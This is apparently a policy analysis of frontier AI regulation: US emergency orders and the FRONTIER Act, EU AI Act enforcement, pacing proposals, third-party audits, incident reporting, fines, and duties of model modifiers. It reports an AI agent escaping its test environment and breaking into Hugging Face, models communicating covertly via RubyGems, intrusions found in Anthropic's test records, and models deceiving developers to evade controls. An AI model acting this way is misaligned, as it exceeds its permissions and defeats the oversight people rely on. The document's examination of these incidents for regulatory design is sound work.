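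3. The order states its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. If the company meets the conditions by repairing its monitoring, the secretary has to rescind the order. Otherwise it expires after 45 days, on day 49.
4. On day 49, the secretary can issue a final order, which requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, on day 139. Renewing it takes a fresh finding.
5. The company can request an expedited hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and, after that, to the appeals court there.

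Congress would receive a copy of each order. Together, the two orders could keep the model out of use for 135 days before any renewal. Even if the company won in court, it might lose most of that time, because the summary gives no deadline for the hearing or ruling. Repeated renewals could also turn an emergency measure into a lasting ban, although the secretary would have to justify the order again every 90 days.

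Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A single violation that continued throughout a 45-day order could therefore cost up to $450 million, which a company expecting billions in sales might decide to pay. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

A model with a 3% chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss at some point in the next decade could fail the bill's test for adequate safeguards, but the secretary might be unable to call the danger "imminent," meaning present or impending, and so be unable to issue an order. Smaller frontier developers would also have no verifier to alert the secretary. The secretary could still issue an order against such a developer, but would have to learn of the danger some other way, such as from an incident report.

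Section 8 might not have prevented the June suspension. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals, might still be able to use export controls. A legislator who wants to rule that out would have to say so explicitly.

### Carrying out the order

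An order to stop a model achieves little if the company cannot carry it out. The shutdown duty in the planned AI Kill Switch Act would always apply, even without a finding of danger, but somebody would still need legal authority to order a shutdown. California may consider something similar. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study of a frontier AI kill switch, due by 16 November, according to PPC Land.

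The June case suggests that companies can already quickly cut off customers' access to a model on the developer's own servers. Stopping a model that has copied itself elsewhere is much harder. No switch or emergency order can recall published weights, so a government that wants to stop an open-weight model has to act before release.

### Restricting a model in the EU

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where that is necessary and appropriate. It does not have to show an emergency. The Commission may talk to the provider first and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. If the provider refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

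This power is broad, but its reach is limited. A US developer could withdraw its model from Europe and still train it, sell it elsewhere and use it internally.

### Licensing and bans

Anderljung and others made an early case for stronger control in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences to release or even develop a model. They also warned that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger.

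To issue an emergency order, the government has to show that a model is dangerous, whereas an applicant for a licence has to show that its model is safe enough. The evidence is weak, and if nobody can tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 3% risk, whoever bears the burden of proof is likely to lose. The choice between the two systems may therefore decide the outcome before anyone has tested the model.

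Licences are also hard to time. Before training, an agency can inspect the company's security and its record with earlier models, but it cannot yet test the new model. It can test much more once the model is ready for release, but by then staff may have been using the model for months and a thief may already have the weights. An agency could require separate licences for training, internal use and release, but this would create three opportunities for delay.

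According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would move up a level only after showing that it had protected against that level's risks. This looks like licensing, but the proposal has no licensing authority, and they do not explain what government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

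The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would replace officials' case-by-case judgements of models with a single decision by Congress that applied to everyone. The length of the accompanying pause would depend partly on how quickly Congress funded the new federal agency and a president staffed it.

### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

Amodei opposes a pause but wants the law to control how fast AI is developed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of frontier development as a whole.

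Amodei would also let the government block releases, training and internal use that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined administrative process. This goes well beyond Anthropic's draft bill, which requires an imminent risk and a judge's approval. Anthropic has not yet circulated a new version, and Cimino said in October that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new for the company to have turned into legislative text.

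The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, though safety work would be exempt. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor faster than people can check the results.

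Across the frontier, the law could cap the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, or stop them training and deploying models above certain levels of ability until their safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second option, while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers the cap. With a cap, officials would at least have a number to check, whereas deciding whether safeguards have caught up would involve the same disputed judgements as a licence.

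Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues and move staff to security and monitoring.

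### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, put these measures into its model of AI progress. The six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay with the models they already have, and the next training run will benefit from what they learn.

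Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the same delay "very substantial". Six weeks may well be expensive for a company in a race, and 18,000 repairs are useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same day. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay properly. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that only the company knows the original start date and decides when it is ready to resume. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month to investors in its October share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

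Waiting periods delay AI progress more because they apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the same period would postpone them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months.

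Suppose, for illustration, that research goes 1.5 times as fast with the old model as with no model, and would go twice as fast with the new one. If the new model is delayed by 60 days, the work researchers do in that time with the old one would have taken 45 days with the new one, so they lose 15 days. Eight such delays would lose them 120 days.

These estimates are very uncertain, and Gould and Bostock's is not an independent check on Lifland's because both come from the same model. Still, they suggest that a 60-day wait would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk. It would provide about a third of a year, and the rest would have to come from longer waits or from the power to block models.

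In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through fog near a canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Anthropic's commitments would slow it to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

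### Objections to a power to stop models

The June suspension is the best argument against giving officials more power, but it is also a good argument for defining that power in writing. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but accepts that a weaker emergency power might make sense to someone who distrusts the president. A president hostile to one company could easily abuse such a power. Lifland replies that disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and that the government should make them because companies will not weigh the public's interests fairly. Written reasons, expiry dates and appeals would not stop every abuse, but as far as anyone could see, Anthropic had none of these protections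 in June.

Regulatory capture is less of a worry with emergency orders than with licensing, because the orders will mostly affect the companies with the most capable models. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, responds that real capture happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate over AI is public. By that standard, the unpublished list of organisations with early access deserves more suspicion than Amodei's essays.

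Stopping a useful model deprives people of its benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. As a rough illustration, suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits over a year. A 45-day suspension would cost at most about $2.5 billion, and less if people received some of the benefits later. The suspension would be worth that cost if it lowered the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by a quarter of a percentage point. Repeated false alarms or a long pause across the industry would quickly weaken the case for suspension.

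Foreign competition is a much stronger objection to slowing every American developer at once than to an emergency order against one model, which would let the others carry on working. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can also slow China, for example by restricting its access to chips. Lifland doubts that any American lead is long enough, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, and concludes that the United States will need an agreement with China.

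## Checking compliance and penalising breaches

Officials can enforce a safety framework, or order a company to stop using a model, only if they know what is happening inside the company. They can learn this from auditors, the developer's incident reports or employees who speak up, or by asking the developer. How far they can trust this information depends partly on who pays the auditors and partly on what the developer loses by breaking the rules.

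### Auditing a plan and assessing it

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will review the alerts from its monitoring software every week. An auditor finds from the records that they did so in 51 weeks out of 52, which is nearly full compliance. An assessor who checks whether the reviews are useful finds that the software monitors only a tenth of what the models do, so most misbehaviour never produces an alert.

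Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would check compliance each year, and a licensed verification organisation would assess very large developers. The bill's July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff, but it could require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and could limit note-taking.

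Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. The text is inconsistent about what officials would see. One clause gives them only the redacted audit, while another requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the Commerce Department the full version. Congress should require the full version, because the department cannot otherwise tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing to the developer.

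### Licensed verification organisations

A verification organisation would apply for a licence by submitting a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would set out the organisation's tests and methods, how the organisation would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe and check repairs, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

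A licensed organisation would have a right of access to unredacted materials, staff and systems, and would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. It would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks warranted it. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for softer wording first. If the organisation later learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a correction. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether the findings can be reproduced.

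The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding that:

- the organisation's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the organisation has departed from its plan so far that it cannot do its job properly
- it is no longer independent of the AI industry
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has failed to meet its duties under the Act
- a model it verified falls short of the Act's standard for acceptable risk.

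An organisation could avoid the last of these by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer then failed to make. This would encourage verifiers to report problems, but possibly too many, because a verifier that listed every conceivable weakness would be well protected.

Losing the licence is also almost the only consequence a verifier faces. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting their findings but sets no fine for it. It also shields them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. If only one or two organisations hold licences, an official may hesitate to revoke one because nobody else could take over the work. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the number and independence of verifiers.

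The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. The deadline could fall about 18 months after enactment, even if the first licence were issued on the same day as the rules.

Audits are also technically limited. Brundage and colleagues grade them on four "assurance levels". The first is the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and relies less on trusting the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider neither the third nor the fourth feasible yet. If a law required audits now, they would therefore catch careless companies more reliably than dishonest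 ones.

### Developers that pay their own checkers

Under the bill, each developer would choose and pay its own auditor and verifier. The obvious objection is that auditors and verifiers will be lenient with a developer so that it renews their contracts.

The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly picked 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the usual one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured some of the emissions, and in the second year auditors earned more if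 their readings had been accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction.

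This strongly supports the objection. The FRONTIER Act's ban on fees that depend on the result would not have solved Gujarat's problem, which was that an honest auditor could lose the customer. The power to order a repeat assessment is closer to what worked, because it resembles the engineers' second measurements. Congress could go further by charging developers a levy and having the Under Secretary assign verifiers, as the experiment did.

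The comparison has limits. Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. A second engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney, but two competent experts could honestly disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. It would be difficult to pay verifiers for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer. Randomly assigning verifiers to developers would also do less to stop them growing close, because there are so few of both.

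Brundage and colleagues want the industry to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. They would have the auditors supervised by a body like the one that oversees accountants in the United States.

Evaluators can avoid the problem of fees by relying on donations. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, the non-profit evaluator METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. It still relies on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, and a company that disliked its conclusions could withdraw both.

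### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has nevertheless published conclusions that Anthropic probably did not welcome. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Three METR researchers assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

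METR's reviewers had Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded. This is a good reason to give checkers confidential material. But the reviewers saw nothing beyond that internal report, so they could not have noticed anything Anthropic had left out of it. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

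METR has also followed a separate part of Anthropic's argument, about AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. By November METR had much more data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Auditing is hard to separate from assessing here, because whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's plan seems to be a compliance question that still has no firm answer after months of expert work.

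Redaction mattered more this time. A companion report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Chan and Huamani write that the company's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot test them.

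### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk team, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on terms set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

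| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | No prior approval |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR only) | Much the same as an employee on the risk team | No veto; Anthropic may redact narrow categories agreed in advance |
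| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| FRONTIER Act verifier (pending) | Everything reasonably necessary | Officials get the full report; the public gets a redacted one |

METR may also say publicly whether it thought Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they hid. The redactions can cover customer data, legal advice and details of how the models are built, among other things, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The right to comment is a modest protection, because a company that redacted bad news would risk METR saying publicly that the redactions were unjustified.

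Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. This makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for the government and their findings can lead to orders and fines, while METR can only publish its findings. Federal law does not require either company to let the evaluators in, or to let them stay after they find something serious.

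### How soon a developer must report an incident

Auditors mostly look back over months, so laws also require developers to report serious incidents as they happen.

| Measure | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | 72 hours after learning enough to believe reasonably that one has occurred | 24 hours, to law enforcement, for the same risk |
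| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

A developer rarely understands an incident within three days, so a first report filed that quickly will often be wrong. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting the developer amend the report. A fifteen-day deadline allows a better report, but a stolen model could be in use abroad well before then.

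Differences in what counts as an incident matter more than differences in deadlines. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is reportable only if it results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. If a thief copied a frontier model but had not yet hurt anyone, the bill would require a report within 72 hours, while the California law might not require one.

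### Who learned of the Hugging Face break-in

These rules would have given Hugging Face little information about the attack on its platform in mid-July 2026. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment on its own initiative and carried out the attack.

OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until July. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the models had also used RubyGems, a platform for sharing software, to communicate before the break-in. Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward later in July.

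SB 53 was in force throughout, but the loss of control did not by itself count as a critical safety incident because nobody had died or been injured. OpenAI might have had to report it under a different heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether that heading applied would have been open to argument.

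Under the FRONTIER Act, the loss of control would have been reportable by itself. The 72-hour reporting period would have started once OpenAI knew enough to reasonably believe it had happened. OpenAI would say that this was in July, but a prosecutor could reply that the traffic OpenAI's engineers saw in May was already enough. Hugging Face could also have filed a report, since the bill opens the same confidential channel to the public, but the Under Secretary is only required to review reports from developers.

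Neither measure requires a developer to notify a company if the developer's model has broken into that company's systems. American data breach laws already require companies to notify people whose personal information leaks, and a similar duty for AI developers would cost little.

A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. After the break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three intrusions into outside systems. In August, while collecting material to share with METR for an outside review, staff came across a set of records the search had missed and found a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million records, of which software flagged 9.2 million for an AI model to examine. That search found nothing else as serious.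 The company says it has notified everyone affected, but in the January case the notice came at least seven months late. A duty to search test records regularly would have helped more here than cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three.

### Employees and other informants

An employee may know about a breach long before an auditor does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a falsified test may have to rely on general employment law.

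The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. An employee could probably make a report through the confidential channel for the public, but nothing in the bill would stop the employer from firing them for it.

The European AI Office now runs a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a separate channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies that build on a model could be unusually good informants, because they test it closely for their own products and can see when its documentation is wrong. But they may be reluctant to complain about a supplier they cannot easily replace.

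Some concerns do not fit any of these channels. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and went public. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem lies more in their culture than in particular rules. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week. Officials cannot open a case over a company's culture, but someone in Robinson's position could tell an auditor what to examine.

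### The EU's first information requests

The European Commission can also ask for information. It prefers to start with informal talks, which a Commission page calls "technical compliance dialogues" and describes as its first tool of choice. In August 2026, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers, it sent its first formal requests for information.

Accounts differ on when the EU sent the information requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies had already received them. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, on the weekend beginning 29 August.

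Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. The safety questions covered security, monitoring after release and independent testing, and came with Commission guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks.

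A provider that ignores one of the Commission's letters, each titled "Simple request for information", or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and then demand changes. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations. Until the environments are ready, it will depend largely on what the companies tell it. By early December, it had announced no fine under these powers.

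### What a breach could cost

Take an invented developer with $50 billion in annual turnover that breaks one rule for 30 days.

| Measure | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Time to earn it back in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | $30 million | 0.06% | 5 hours |
| California SB 53 (in force) | $1 million | 0.002% | 10 minutes |

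The EU figure is 3% of turnover, the cap given in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The alternative cap of €15 million matters only for smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both allow $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a new violation, but for SB 53 the table assumes that a court would count the 30 days as a single violation.

Suppose that a test the developer had promised to run would delay a launch by a month and cost $100 million in profit. Skipping it would pay under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act even if the developer were certain to face the maximum fine. Under the EU's cap, it would pay only if the chance of the maximum fine were below about 7%, since

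$100 million ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 0.067.

The gap is probably narrower in practice, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. Google's parent company has an annual turnover of more than $400 billion, so the fine was roughly a fortieth of the limit. The same fraction of $1.5 billion is about $38 million, close to the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

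Smaller companies, by contrast, could face a larger fine under the FRONTIER Act than in the EU. A developer with $100 million in turnover would face at most €15 million in the EU but still $30 million under the FRONTIER Act, or 30% of its turnover. A fixed daily fine burdens a start-up far more than a large company, whereas a percentage of turnover treats them more evenly.

Besides fines, court orders and bad publicity can deter breaches. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, and defying an emergency order would carry fines ten times as high and possible prison sentences. A company preparing to sell shares may fear a published finding that it broke its safety plan more than any fine in the table. But such a finding depends on somebody discovering the breach, and a developer that expects to pay $1 million for a breach has little financial reason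 to help uncover it.

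## Dividing duties among companies that build on the same model

A fine can deter only the company that has the duty, and it may be unclear which company that is when several have worked on one model. Suppose company A trains a model with 400 billion parameters, using 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Company B fine-tunes the model to answer customers' complaints, company C builds B's version into a help-desk product, and company D, a retailer, uses that product. All four do business in the EU.

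A is the provider of a general-purpose model. Because the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, A has the heavier duties for systemic risk. C is the provider of an AI system, meaning a finished product built around a model, and D is a deployer. C's and D's duties depend mainly on how people use the product. Using it to answer complaints brings few duties, but using it to rank job applicants would make it a high-risk system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns companies to anticipate such changes. The duties for uses such as ranking applicants now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

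B is the hard case, because the AI Act does not specify when a company that changes somebody else's model becomes a provider.

### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For B, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train A's model on another five trillion tokens. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute, so companies modifying large models would reach a fixed threshold with less data.

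If B could not be expected to know A's total and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if A's model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not.

If B uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and knows A's total, B is not a provider, because it has used only 14% of that total. If B does not know the total, the same work makes it a provider. B therefore has a good reason to ask A for the figure, though A has little reason to disclose it.

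The rule applies only to a company acting independently of A. If B is A's contractor, A remains the provider. The Commission also considers who controls the weights, so A might count as the modifier if B fine-tunes the model through A's online service and never holds a copy.

In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to exceed the EU threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. By March 2026 a prominent one had. The coding-tool company Cursor confirmed, after users found references to Kimi, that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor vice-president said only about a quarter of the compute came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). That would make Cursor's own compute about three times the original model's, or nine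 times the EU threshold. For Composer 2.5, released in May, the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) put Cursor's share of the total at 85%.

### What B has to do as a provider

If the modified model is an ordinary one, B's duties cover only what B changed. B must document the modification, have a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. If B is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

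If A's model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's version does too. B must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. B cannot do this properly by examining only its own changes, because a new danger may come from combining them with abilities the model already had.

B can also turn an ordinary model into a systemic-risk one, because a provider that starts from existing weights has to include the compute used to train those weights in its total.

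| A's model (FLOP) | B's modification (FLOP) | Is B a provider? | B's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴, A's total known | No | None as a model provider |
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴, A's total unknown | Yes | Systemic risk |
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Systemic risk |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Yes | Ordinary, for the modification |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Systemic risk, as the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
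| 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No | None, although the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ |

The last row looks like a gap in the rule. If A had done all the training itself, it would have had the heavier duties. Because B did the last quarter of it, A's model is below the threshold and B is not a provider. The rule also applies to each modifier separately, so two companies that each added 30% could both stay outside it. The Commission could still decide that such a change was significant, or designate the model.

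### Counting the original run in the United States

American lawmakers count the total compute used to make the finished model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The FRONTIER Act has almost the same wording. In the running example, A's 3.6 × 10²⁵ and a modification of 1.2 × 10²⁵ add up to 4.8 × 10²⁵, so neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover anyone.

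Total compute matters a great deal when the base model is larger. Suppose A used 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and B added 3 × 10²⁴. B's version took 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so it is a frontier model, though B contributed only 3% of the compute. B would be far below the EU's one-third threshold.

Whether B is a frontier *developer* in California is less clear. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) thinks the statute seems to include the base model's compute. If so, Airbnb might qualify by fine-tuning Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's compute, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check whether Airbnb qualifies. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute, which could mean that B has to use all of it itself. The FRONTIER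 Act leaves out that phrase, so B would find it harder to argue that it is not a frontier developer under that act.

Counting the inherited compute has the drawback of covering companies that do little AI development, but ignoring it lets a company sell a near-frontier model without a frontier developer's duties. Curl would count the total compute but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. The FRONTIER Act similarly limits its stricter duties to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A hotel-booking site that fine-tuned a large model would probably stay in the lowest tier.

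California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have applied a fixed threshold, covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a California Assembly analysis. For a base model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the EU's threshold would be 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 13 times as high. Because the EU's threshold is proportional to the base model's training compute, larger modifications fall below it as base models grow.

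SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The blog post *More on SB 53* asks whether the original developer would have to report on changes made by a possibly anonymous stranger. That seems unlikely, because the duty applies to a developer that deploys the modified version, and the original developer isn't deploying it.

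### Affiliates

California's SB 53 adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, direct or indirect, so a developer cannot become "small" by moving its revenue to another subsidiary.

The FRONTIER Act is also meant to count affiliates' revenue and AI spending together, but its definition of an affiliate may be faulty. The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its laboratory directly. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue could then argue that its parent's billions don't count and that it is below the $50 million threshold. A court might reject that argument, but Congress could prevent it by copying California's phrase "directly or indirectly".

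Neither measure adds up affiliates' compute in the same explicit way. If one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its sister company trains it further with another 6 × 10²⁵, the result is a frontier model, but on the narrow reading of SB 53, neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

### Cheap changes with large effects

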